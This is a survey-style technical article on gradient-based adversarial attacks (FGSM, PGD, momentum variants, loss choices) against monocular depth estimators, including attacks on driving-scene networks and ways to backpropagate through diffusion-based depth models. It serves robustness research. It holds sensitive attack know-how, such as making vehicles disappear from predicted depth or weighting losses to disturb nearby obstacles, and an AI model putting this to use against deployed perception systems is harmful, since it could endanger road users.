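# Gradient-Based Adversarial Examples Against Monocular Depth Estimators

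## Depth from one image, and what an adversarial example is

In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) changed each pixel value in a photograph taken from a moving car by at most 2 percent of its range. The altered photograph looked identical to the original, but the car ahead no longer appeared in the distances that a neural network predicted for the scene.

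The network was a monocular depth estimator, which takes one image and predicts the distance to the surface at each pixel. This grid of distances is called a depth map. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous driving, augmented reality and computational photography among the uses of the technique. People use it largely because one ordinary camera costs less than the stereo rig or depth sensor it replaces.

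The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network produce the wrong output. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker computes the gradient, which is how quickly the error in the output would rise or fall as each pixel value changes, and uses it to adjust all the pixels.

### Why one image leaves depth open

With two cameras a known distance apart, you can calculate a point's depth from the shift between its positions in the two images. A single image provides no such shift. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) points out that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image. Most of those scenes are physically implausible, so a good guess is still possible, but the overall scale remains ambiguous because a room and an accurate dollhouse copy of it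 can look the same.

An object of real height H, at distance Z from a camera with focal length f (in pixels), covers h = fH/Z pixels, so Z = fH/h. If f = 700, a car 1.5 m tall that covers 70 pixels is 15 m away, but a toy car 15 cm tall covers the same 70 pixels from 1.5 m. The focal length adds a second unknown, since doubling both f and Z leaves h unchanged. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example, a photograph of a blank wall that could be one metre away or five.

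So the network has to learn what scenes usually look like and infer distance from cues. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, list the cues known from human vision: position in the frame, apparent size, occlusion, fineness of texture, converging lines, shading, focus blur and distant haze. On a flat road, position alone is enough to calculate distance if the camera's height Y is known, because an object that touches the ground y pixels below the horizon is at distance Z = fY/y. With f = 700 again and a camera 1.5 m above the road, an object that touches the ground 70 pixels below the horizon is 15 m away.

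Van Dijk and de Croon then tested which cue MonoDepth, a well-known network at the time, used to estimate distance. They cut cars out of driving images and pasted them into other driving images, varying position and size separately. The predicted distance changed with the car's position but not with its size. The network also needed a strong edge where an object met the ground, and it predicted flat road surface where a fridge and a dog had been pasted onto the road. Wong and colleagues concluded from their attacks that the networks they tested relied heavily on edges for the scale of the scene, and on surroundings far from an object for that object's depth.

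These findings are about old networks. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 large pretrained vision models and found that human-like depth cues emerge in the larger, more recent ones. Estimators built on such models may therefore use size as a cue, even though MonoDepth does not.

### Metres, or only proportions

Whether an estimator's output is in metres depends largely on its training data. Eigen and colleagues trained on depth measured by a Kinect sensor indoors and by a laser scanner (LiDAR) on a car outdoors. A network trained to reproduce these measurements outputs metres, at least for scenes and cameras like those in its training set.

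Measured depth is expensive, so many researchers turned to stereo pairs instead. From the left image, the network predicts disparity, the sideways shift in pixels between the left and right views. The training program uses these shifts to rebuild the right image, and the mismatch with the real right image is the training error. Since the distance B between the cameras is known, the depth in metres is Z = fB/disparity. Training on video works similarly, with a second network that estimates how the camera moved between frames, but the true length of that movement is unknown. If the movement and every distance in the scene doubled, the frames would be the same, so video-trained networks give depth only up to an unknown scale.

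Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of output. Metric depth is in metres. Scale-invariant depth must be multiplied by an unknown factor to match the true depth. Affine-invariant depth also needs an unknown shift, so the true depth g and the prediction p are related by g = s·p + t, where the model does not provide s or t.

Since about 2020, general-purpose estimators have taken over. They aim at any photograph, indoors or out, and most start from a large pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns the image into features. Several of the best known predict relative depth:

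- *Depth Anything V2* (2024) predicts affine-invariant inverse depth, that is, disparity with unknown scale and shift. Its developers trained a teacher model on synthetic images, used it to label 62 million real ones, and trained the final models on those labels. They also fine-tuned separate versions that output metres.
- Marigold, which *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) introduced, is the image generator Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to produce affine-invariant depth.
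- MoGe, from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MoGe*, predicts a 3D point for every pixel, again up to scale and shift, and derives the depth map and the focal length from the points. *MoGe-2* (2025) adds an output that predicts the missing metric scale.

Others predict depth directly in metres, which makes the focal length matter. *Metric3D v2* (2024) converts its training data to one standard camera, so a user has to supply the real focal length to recover depth in metres. *Depth Pro* (2024) can estimate the focal length from the image. Its successor, *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026), predicts inverse depth normalised by focal length and converts it to metres using a known or estimated focal length.

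### Datasets and error measures

Papers on these attacks often use two datasets, KITTI and NYUv2. KITTI contains driving scenes recorded with cameras and a rotating LiDAR scanner on a car. Its images are about 1242 by 375 pixels, and a single scan gives depth at only about 5 percent of those pixels. NYUv2 covers 464 indoor scenes, filmed at 640 by 480 pixels with a Kinect, and researchers usually test on the same 654 images.

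Three measures of error are standard. In their formulas, pᵢ is the predicted depth at pixel i, gᵢ is the reference depth at that pixel, and n is the number of pixels with a reference depth.

- Root mean squared error, in metres: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − gᵢ)²].
- Absolute relative error: (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ| / gᵢ.
- The share of pixels within a factor of 1.25, often written δ₁: the fraction for which the larger of pᵢ/gᵢ and gᵢ/pᵢ is below 1.25.

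Here is an image of three pixels:

| Pixel | Reference (m) | Prediction (m) | Error (m) | Relative error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Car | 10 | 13 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Building | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0.10 | 1.11 |

The RMSE is √[(0.25 + 9 + 16)/3], or about 2.9 m, and the building contributes most of it. The car contributes most to the absolute relative error, which is 0.17. At two of the three pixels, the predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

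Current models do far better than that on the standard test sets. In the November 2026 evaluation by Jiang and colleagues, Metric3D v2, given the focal length, had an absolute relative error of 0.052 on KITTI, with 98.0 percent of pixels within the factor. MoGe-3 reached 0.061 and 97.3 percent on NYUv2. The models are weakest at estimating scale. Without the focal length, Depth Pro's share of pixels within the factor on KITTI fell from 88.8 to 38.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues counted an image as failed when fewer than half its pixels were within the factor, and across seven everyday datasets the best of their 18 model evaluations failed on 7.7 percent of images. In 78.8 percent of all the failures they collected, the model got the shape of the scene right and only its size wrong. These errors occurred without an attacker, so an attack study has to report the model's ordinary error next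 to its error under attack.

### What counts as an attack

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in the usual way, as a natural-looking input that is made by a small, well-crafted change to a real input and for which the network gives the wrong output. If x is the original image, the adversarial example is x + v, where the perturbation v is an array of small values, one for each pixel value in x.

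The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any single value. Some papers state it on a scale from 0 to 1 and others in steps of 1/255, the spacing of brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. The 0.02 that Wong and colleagues used in the opening example is about five of these steps. The budget does not limit how many values the attacker may change, and usually nearly all of them change.

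In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access and has to query the model or use a perturbation made for a different model.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) formulate a few attacker goals for depth estimation in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*. Let f be the estimator, L a measure of error and y the reference depth map.

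- Untargeted: choose v within the budget to maximise L(f(x + v), y). Any error will do, in any direction.
- Targeted: choose a depth map y′ and minimise L(f(x + v), y′). The target might put one cyclist at 100 m and leave everything else in place, or it might replace the whole scene.
- Universal: find a single v that does damage when added to many different images.

All of this vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, and it does not fit depth perfectly. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and an attack succeeds when it pushes an image across the decision boundary between one label and another. Depth is continuous, so an attack on a depth estimator succeeds by degree. A car at 10 m can come out at 10.1 m, 13 m or 40 m. To report a success rate, an author must first choose a threshold for how large an error counts as success.

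The choice of error measure affects how strong an attack appears. Suppose an attack on the three-pixel image moves the car's predicted depth from 13 m to 40 m, so that it merges with the building behind it. The RMSE rises from 2.9 to 17.5 m and the absolute relative error from 0.17 to 1.07, but the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth stays at two in three, because the car was already outside that range. A reader who saw only that share would conclude that the attack did nothing. For targeted attacks, error is measured against the attacker's target instead of the true depth, so a lower error means a more successful attack. If the attacker wanted 40 m and got 30 m, the relative error at that pixel is 0.25.

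Relative depth also makes it harder to measure how much a prediction has changed, even without an attacker. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested nine general-purpose models, including Depth Anything V2, Metric3D v2, MoGe, Depth Pro and Marigold, on rendered scenes with changes to the lighting, materials, objects or camera. The models were fairly robust to new lighting and less robust to new materials and camera rotation. For models that predict affine-invariant depth, however, they did not measure how far a prediction had moved from the model's earlier one, because they saw no clear way to choose the scale and shift without the true depth. Anyone who attacks such a model must also decide how to choose the scale and shift before calling a change in its output an error.

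### From classifiers to depth

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly perceptible changes, computed by maximising a classifier's prediction error, made it mislabel images. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, mislabel the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes the full allowed change in one step. Kurakin and colleagues replaced that step with several smaller ones, clipped to stay within the same limit, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that this gave better results. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one perturbation could make a classifier mislabel most natural images. By 2017 the repeated-step attack was also called projected gradient descent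 (PGD), and it became a standard test of robustness.

In *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (November 2019), Hu and Okatani attacked an indoor depth network on NYUv2. With a budget of 0.05 and ten steps, the attack raised the RMSE from 0.555 to 1.465 m and the absolute relative error from 0.126 to 0.419, and reduced the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 from 84.3 to 24.9 percent. Hu and Okatani wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported the vulnerability before, but Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier universal attack by Mopuri and colleagues that already worked on depth estimation, so their new step was to compute a separate perturbation for each image.

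In March 2020, Zhang and colleagues published attacks, tested on the KITTI dataset, that changed the predicted distance of chosen objects, for example from 20 m to 80 m. In June, Wong and colleagues published attacks that shifted the whole depth map towards a scene they chose. The networks in all three studies are now old, but researchers have continued to report vanishing objects. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues projected light onto a real object and made parts of objects disappear from the predicted scene. They searched for a harmful pattern with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients.

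## The gradient attack applied to a depth map, step by step

An evolutionary search, like the one Kusakabe and colleagues ran with their projector, has to try many patterns and keep the most harmful ones. An attacker who has the model's weights needs only one forward and one backward run of the network to find the direction in which to change every pixel value. Most attacks repeat this pair of runs.

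### One iteration

Let x be the original image, with every value between 0 and 1, and let xₜ be the altered image after t steps. The attacker first runs xₜ through the estimator f to get the depth map f(xₜ).

The attacker must then reduce the whole map to one number, the loss. Brightening a pixel may raise the predicted depth in one place and lower it in another, so the attacker needs a measure of which maps are worse to decide whether to brighten or darken it. In an untargeted attack, the loss L(f(xₜ), y) is usually a distance between the predicted depth map f(xₜ) and the reference map y.

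If the loss is mean squared error, its slope with respect to the predicted depth pᵢ is 2(pᵢ − gᵢ)/n, where gᵢ is the reference depth and n is the number of pixels. For the kerb, the car and the building in the earlier example, with errors of +0.5, +3 and −4 m, the slopes are +0.33, +2 and −2.67. An attack on this loss therefore starts by trying to increase the car's predicted depth and decrease the building's. It enlarges the errors the model already makes and gives the most weight to the largest.

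Backpropagation carries these slopes from the depth map back to the pixels. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, write out the quantity involved, the Jacobian J. This is a table with one row for each output value and one column for each input value, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. For a plain network of K layers,

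J = D_K W_K · … · D₂ W₂ · D₁ W₁,

where each W holds the weights of one layer, and each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the current image. The program never has to build J. It starts with the row of loss slopes, multiplies it by the matrices of the last layer, then by those of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the image. The result is the gradient ∇L, with one number for each pixel value. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but in an attack the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

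The attacker now moves each pixel value a little in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result twice. The first clip keeps each value within the budget ε of the original. The second keeps it between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the range of a real image. Suppose the budget is 0.02, the step is 0.005 and the gradient stays positive. A value that starts at 0.40 reaches 0.42 after four steps and stops there. A value that starts at 0.99 stops at 1 after two steps, having changed by only half the budget.

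### Four update rules

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) stops after one iteration. It moves every value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

This step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel value with a tiny influence on the loss changes as much as one with a large influence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient at each new image:

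xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))}.

Zhang and colleagues call this attack I-FGSM and start it from the unaltered image. The form of PGD that became standard for classifiers starts from a random point within the budget. Hu and Okatani treat the two names as synonyms and chose the attack because researchers considered it the strongest attack that uses only the gradient.

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, steps along a running total of the gradients so far instead of the latest one:

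gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁, and then xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)}.

Here g is the running total, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Dividing by that sum stops one iteration with a steep gradient from outweighing the others. The factor μ sets how fast old gradients fade. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1, so old gradients kept their full weight. The running total steadies the direction of the attack and can carry the image past a poor local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though much larger errors exist elsewhere.

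Wong and colleagues used plain gradient descent, without the sign function. Their Algorithm 1 starts from an empty perturbation, v₀ = 0, and repeats

vₙ₊₁ = Clip(vₙ) − η · ∇ℓ,

with one more clip at the end. The minus sign is there because their attack is targeted, so it tries to shrink ℓ, the distance to the chosen depth map. In each step, the influential pixel values move a long way and the others hardly move. The drawback is that the length of a step now depends on how steep the gradient is, so the learning rate η needs tuning for each network and budget.

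The algorithm as published clips the perturbation to the budget but does not clip the resulting image to valid pixel values. Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations were faint on white surfaces and guessed that this was because white is at the limit of the valid range. But black is at the other limit, and black vehicles received large changes, so they left the question open.

An attack takes longer with more iterations. FGSM requires one forward and one backward pass. Wong and colleagues ran 500 iterations, which took about 12 seconds per frame on a GeForce GTX 1080. A single prediction took 22 milliseconds on the same card.

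### The first-order picture

For a small perturbation v, the depth map moves by approximately J·v, the Jacobian times the perturbation. For the depth dⱼ at one pixel, this means

Δdⱼ ≈ Σᵢ Jⱼᵢ vᵢ,

where the sum runs over all input values. The loss behaves the same way and changes by about Σᵢ vᵢ · ∂ᵢL, where ∂ᵢL is the gradient's entry for input value i. Since no vᵢ may exceed ε in size, no term of the sum can exceed ε·|∂ᵢL|. Setting vᵢ = ε · sign(∂ᵢL) brings every term up to that maximum at once. So the largest possible gain is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients, and FGSM attains it, as long as the loss really is linear over that distance.

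Balda and colleagues also derive the best step for other limits. Sign steps suit a limit on the perturbation's largest entry. If the attacker instead limits its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, as in plain gradient descent.

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. A colour image of 640 by 192 pixels, the size that Wong and colleagues used for driving scenes, has 640 × 192 × 3 = 368,640 input values. Suppose that these values are on a scale from 0 to 1 and that one predicted depth has a sensitivity of 0.001 m per unit to each of them. With a budget of 0.02, each value can then shift the depth by up to 0.00002 m. If every change has the sign that increases the depth, the total shift is 368,640 × 0.00002, or about 7.4 m. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical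 shift grows with the square root of the number of values. It is 607 × 0.00002, or about 0.012 m. The aligned perturbation therefore has about 600 times the effect of the random one, although both change every value by the same amount.

The 7.4 m applies to one depth value, but the image above has 122,880, all sharing one perturbation. Suppose the attacker wants to raise two depth values, and changing any of half the inputs moves them in opposite directions. Those inputs can raise one depth only by lowering the other, so the two can rise by only about 3.7 m on average. Neighbouring pixels on the same surface probably respond alike, which makes their depths easy to shift together, but a whole map that has to change in a complicated way will move less than the single-value calculation suggests.

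Wong and colleagues ran two small tests of linearity. In the first, they took a perturbation that flipped the predicted scene from left to right and added only 25, 50 or 75 percent of it to the image. Parts of the scene flipped smoothly as the fraction grew. In the second, they added a perturbation that brought the scene 10 percent closer to one that moved it 10 percent farther away, and the sum left the prediction close to the original. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two perturbations nearly cancelled, so the network received almost the original photograph. Still, a linear model predicts that perturbations for opposite effects should be near-opposites. Both tests are single examples that readers judge by eye.

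The linear approximation fails in several ways. The slopes in the D matrices change as the image changes, so a direction that was best at the start may be poor halfway through. This is why the attack recalculates the gradient at each step. Models that predict disparity add another nonlinearity, because depth is proportional to 1/disparity. If a disparity of 20 pixels means 20 m, then a drop of 10 pixels moves the surface to 40 m, and a further drop of 5 moves it to 80 m. For some perturbations v, J·v is also zero, and Balda and colleagues point out that one then needs the higher-order terms to see any effect.

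### Regression attacks as an optimisation problem

Squared error is curved even where the network is perfectly linear. In a longer paper, Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, work out what this means for networks that output continuous values. Regression has no decision boundary to cross, so they define the attack simply as making the output error as large as possible:

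maximise ‖y − f(x + v)‖² while keeping v within its limit.

They replace f(x + v) by f(x) + J·v and write r = f(x) − y for the error that the model already makes. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise becomes

2 rᵀJv + ‖Jv‖².

The first term measures how much the perturbation enlarges existing errors. It is linear in v, so maximising it within a convex limit is a convex programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Here the solution is a formula, the sign step of FGSM. The attacker can also add other convex constraints on the perturbation, and the problem remains convex.

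However, the first term vanishes at the unaltered image if the attacker uses the model's own prediction as the reference, a natural choice because attackers seldom have laser-measured depth for a camera image. The error r is then zero, so the gradient is zero too, and an attack that starts there never changes the image. Balda and colleagues solve this by computing the first gradient at a random point inside the budget, as PGD does.

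The alternative is to keep the second term and look for the perturbation that the network magnifies most. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the best perturbation is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ, scaled to that limit. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack puts the entire change on the single input value with the strongest effect. The usual limit applies to each value separately. The best perturbation then has every value at +ε or −ε, and finding the right combination of signs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Balda and colleagues use a greedy shortcut that starts with the input value that has the strongest effect, then chooses one sign at a time so that each new contribution reinforces the total so far.

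That shortcut needs the whole Jacobian J in memory. For a 640 by 192 depth estimator, J has 122,880 rows and 368,640 columns. That is about 45 billion entries, or about 180 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Backpropagation avoids storing J, so attacks on depth use the first-order method.

Balda and colleagues tested their attacks on autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images, and on a network that colours grey photographs, but not on depth estimators. The autoencoders were fairly robust. On the colouring network, repeated small steps lowered output quality by more than 10 decibels, a more than tenfold increase in mean squared error. On the autoencoder for handwritten digits, a single step that used the second term was competitive even with repeated first-order steps. Part of FGSM's disadvantage from taking only one step may therefore come from the curvature of the squared error rather than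 from nonlinearity in the network.

### Untargeted attacks with full access

Zhang and colleagues compared FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM on four depth networks for driving scenes. The networks shared one decoder design but had different encoders: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and VGG-16, all convolutional networks originally built for classification. The attacks ran on all 6,852 validation images of the KITTI depth dataset, cropped to 929 by 321 pixels. The reference depth came from several consecutive laser scans and covered about 30 percent of the pixels.

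The loss was the L2 distance between prediction and reference. Zhang and colleagues set the budget to 16 and the step size to 1, and ran the two repeated attacks for 20 iterations. They do not name the scale, but the numbers fit brightness levels out of 255. On that scale, the budget would be about 0.063 of the full range, three times the largest that Wong and colleagues allowed.

The RMSE of the ResNet-18 model rose from 4.22 m to 11.54 m under FGSM and to 35.05 m under PGD. Across the four models, FGSM multiplied the error by 2.6 to 2.8, and PGD by 5.4 to 10.1. PGD added about four times as much error as FGSM to the ResNet-18 model, so the loss is not linear over the whole budget. If it were, the gradient would be the same everywhere and PGD would gain nothing over a single step. Momentum made the attack slightly weaker on all four models, perhaps because the running total still contains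 gradients from earlier versions of the image. Momentum's advantage appears mainly on models other than the attacked one.

ResNet-50 was the most accurate model on clean images, and its error rose the most under attack, from 4.17 to 42.27 m. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with an earlier claim that more accurate models are more vulnerable. Their figures give that claim little support, because the four models' clean errors differ by at most about half a metre, and VGG-16 was less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images but had the larger error under PGD.

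These networks are several generations old. In the most direct recent test, *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked DINOv2, a large family of pretrained vision encoders. They used the smallest version, ViT-S/14, which has 21 million parameters, and kept it frozen, with a depth head that turned its features into a depth map. The attacker had full access to both the encoder and the head, and maximised the RMSE for 50 iterations on NYUv2. The perturbation budget was 3/255, or about 0.012, less than a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' budget.

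Without a defence, PGD raised the RMSE from 0.55 to 6.41 m and MI-FGSM raised it to 6.28 m, in rooms that are mostly only a few metres deep. A third attack, SIA, is designed to work even if the image is processed before it reaches the model. It makes copies of the image, randomly resizes, flips, rotates or adds noise to blocks within each copy, and averages the gradient over the copies. SIA raised the undefended model's RMSE less than the other two attacks, to 4.11 m.

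Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found far less damage to the same encoder family in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. They attacked two larger versions of DINOv2 on NYUv2 with ten iterations of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The RMSE rose from 0.396 to 0.645 m for ViT-B/14 and from 0.373 to 0.588 m for ViT-L/14. For ViT-B/14, the absolute relative error rose from 0.100 to 0.168.

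| Study | Model | Budget | Iterations | Clean RMSE (m) | FGSM (m) | PGD (m) | MI-FGSM (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, KITTI | ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 20 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 | 32.37 |
| | VGG-16 | 16/255 | 20 | 4.42 | 11.5 | 37.40 | 36.23 |
| | ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 20 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 | 38.37 |
| | ResNet-101 | 16/255 | 20 | 4.70 | 12.54 | 25.25 | 24.52 |
| Belousov and colleagues, NYUv2 | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 3/255 | 50 | 0.55 | – | 6.41 | 6.28 |
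| Lao and colleagues, NYUv2 | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 8/255 | 10 | 0.396 | – | 0.645 | – |
| | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 8/255 | 10 | 0.373 | – | 0.588 | – |

Lao and colleagues raised the error by about 60 percent, while Belousov and colleagues multiplied it by nearly twelve with less than half the budget. The two attacks differ in the number of iterations and in the loss (Lao and colleagues used the mean absolute difference), and the encoders differ in size. Neither study separates the effects of these factors. Size alone probably does not explain the gap, because Belousov and colleagues also attacked all three encoders on image retrieval (finding other photographs of the same place), and all three failed almost completely. The attack settings are a more likely cause. If so, the smaller figures show what one short attack achieved and are weak evidence of how much error a stronger attack could cause within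 the same budget.

### General-purpose and diffusion models

As of December 2026, arXiv appears to have no papers with white-box gradient results for Depth Anything, Metric3D, MoGe or Marigold. Nugent and colleagues tested models from all four families, but with scene changes that they did not optimise against the model. Such changes are closer to the random signs in the example above than to the aligned ones, so a model can stay accurate under new lighting and still be easy to attack.

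All the update rules above apply without modification to the first three families, because each turns an image into its output in a single forward pass. Only the measurements are missing. Depth Anything V2 and MoGe use encoders that started out as DINOv2, so the results on DINOv2 are the closest available evidence. Those results are an imperfect guide, since both encoders were trained further and paired with much larger decoders.

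Marigold is harder to attack this way, because it builds its depth map in several passes. As *Marigold* (2025), a follow-up paper by the model's developers, explains, the encoder of Stable Diffusion first compresses the photograph into a code, here called z. In training, the program mixes a compressed depth map d₀ with random noise,

dₜ = √ᾱₜ · d₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise,

where ᾱₜ falls as t grows, so that later versions contain more noise. The network learns to remove the noise with the photograph's code as a guide. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise, denoises it step by step until it reaches d₀, and passes the result to a decoder that produces the depth map.

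A gradient has to travel back along this whole chain. Write one denoising step as dₜ₋₁ = hₜ(dₜ, z). The photograph influences the result of that step in two ways: directly through z, and indirectly through dₜ, which earlier steps computed from the same z. If Sₜ is the Jacobian of dₜ with respect to z, the chain rule gives

Sₜ₋₁ = Aₜ Sₜ + Bₜ,

where Aₜ and Bₜ are the Jacobians of hₜ with respect to dₜ and z. The starting noise does not depend on the photograph, so S is zero there, and each denoising step adds its own contribution. Backpropagation computes the effect of all these terms on the loss without building the matrices, just as it does for an ordinary network, and finishes by passing through the encoder to the pixels.

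This takes much more computation, though. With 10 denoising steps and 50 attack iterations, the attacker runs 500 forward and 500 backward passes through the denoising network. The program must also store the intermediate results of every denoising step or recompute them during the backward pass. An attacker could avoid most of this work by backpropagating through only the last step or two, but the gradient would then leave out the photograph's influence on the earlier steps.

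The random start adds another difficulty, because each draw of noise gives a slightly different depth map, and so a different gradient, for the same photograph. If the attacker fixes the noise, the calculation is exact, but the victim will probably run the model with different noise, and the perturbation may then do less harm. Averaging the gradient over several draws should produce a perturbation that works for most of them, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of draws.

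## Choosing the loss the attack optimises

FGSM, PGD and the other update rules work with any loss that has a gradient. Attacks on classifiers usually use the network's training loss, but attacks on depth estimators have no default. Zhang and colleagues maximised the L2 distance to the reference, Belousov and colleagues the RMSE, and Lao and colleagues the mean absolute difference. The choice of loss affects which parts of the scene the attack distorts and, in some set-ups, whether the attack can start.

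### Five losses and the pixels they favour

Hu and Okatani compared five losses. With pᵢ for the predicted depth at pixel i, gᵢ for the reference depth and n for the number of pixels, four of them have short formulas:

- L1: (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|
- L2: (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − gᵢ)²
- Relative error: (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ| / gᵢ
- Log error: (1/n) Σ |log₁₀ pᵢ − log₁₀ gᵢ|

The other is a combined loss from earlier work on training depth networks, l_depth + l_grad + l_normal. Write eᵢ = |pᵢ − gᵢ| for the error at a pixel and F(e) = ln(e + 0.5). Then

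l_depth = (1/n) Σ F(eᵢ),

l_grad = (1/n) Σ [F(|∇ₓ eᵢ|) + F(|∇_y eᵢ|)],

l_normal = (1/n) Σ (1 − cos θᵢ).

Here ∇ₓ eᵢ and ∇_y eᵢ are the changes in the error from one pixel to the next, across and down the image, and θᵢ is the angle between the surface normals (the directions perpendicular to the surface) in the two depth maps. In training, l_grad and l_normal help the network to get edges and surface slopes right. An attacker who maximises them gains from errors that vary between neighbouring pixels and from surfaces that tilt, but gains almost nothing from moving a whole wall back by a metre.

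An example with two surfaces, one at 5 m and the other at 50 m, shows which pixels each loss favours. Both predictions are 10 percent too large, at 5.5 m and 55 m. The ratios below compare the attacker's gain at the near pixel with that at the far pixel when both predictions move slightly further by the same number of metres, the same percentage or the same disparity.

| Loss | Value at 5 m and at 50 m | Gain per metre | Gain per unit of fractional change | Gain per unit of disparity |
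|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 and 5 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 100 |
| L2 | 0.25 and 25 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 100 | 1 : 1,000 |
| Relative | 0.1 and 0.1 | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
| Log | 0.041 and 0.041 | 10 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10 |
| l_depth only | 0 and 1.70 | 5.5 : 1 | 1 : 1.8 | 1 : 18 |

How much a loss favours distant pixels depends on how the network responds to a change in the image. If a perturbation changes all depths by about the same percentage, L2 gives a pixel ten times as far away 100 times the weight of the near one. In a network that predicts disparity, the same small change in disparity changes the predicted depth of a surface ten times as far away by 100 times as many metres, so even the relative loss favours distant surfaces. An attacker who wants to disturb nearby obstacles in such a model could apply L1 to the disparity, which weights both pixels equally.

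The losses also differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. For a surface at 10 m, a prediction of 5 m has an L1 error of 5 and a relative error of 0.5, while a prediction of 20 m has an L1 error of 10 and a relative error of 1. Depth cannot fall below zero, so an underestimate's relative error cannot exceed 1, while an overestimate's has no upper limit. Under the log loss, halving and doubling the depth both give an error of 0.30.

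### How much the loss matters in practice

Hu and Okatani ran the attack with each loss for five iterations on NYUv2, with a budget of 0.1. The network's RMSE without an attack was 0.555 m.

| Loss the attack maximised | RMSE after the attack (m) |
|---|---|
| L2 | 1.842 |
| Log | 1.783 |
| L1 | 1.778 |
| Combined | 1.718 |
| Relative | 1.694 |

The highest RMSE is only 9 percent above the lowest, whereas increasing the number of iterations from one to five with the L1 loss raised the RMSE by 56 percent, from 1.139 to 1.778 m.

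The choice of error measure also favoured L2. For a single image, the L2 loss is the square of the RMSE, so the perturbation that maximises one also maximises the other. The relative loss gives more weight to near surfaces, which contribute little to the RMSE, and it came last. The order might well have been different if Hu and Okatani had reported the absolute relative error instead.

The spread is probably small because L1, L2, the relative loss and the log loss all push each depth prediction further from the reference. They differ only in how heavily they weight each depth pixel, and the sign function discards much of that difference. Changing the loss reverses the step at an image value only if increasing that value raises the error at some depth pixels and lowers it at others, and the new weights change which effect is larger.

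The weight L2 gives to distant surfaces also depends on the scene's range of distances. In a room with surfaces 2 to 4 m away, the farthest counts 4 times as much as the nearest for the same percentage change in depth. On a road with surfaces 5 to 80 m away, it counts 256 times as much, so the choice of loss could matter much more there. Hu and Okatani tested only one network, on indoor scenes. Their step size was also ten times the budget, so every step sent each image value to one end of its allowed range, and none of the attacks could make fine adjustments.

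The choice of loss matters little for an untargeted attack indoors. A sensible default is the loss that matches the error measure reported in the results.

### Ground truth or the model's own prediction

An untargeted loss also needs a reference map. In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) had the attacker maximise the squared error against the true value. They noted that this assumes the perturbation leaves the true value unchanged. Some of their data described houses and towns, and a changed input could describe a house or town with a different true value. The assumption is safer for photographs, since making a few pixels slightly brighter does not change the distances in the scene.

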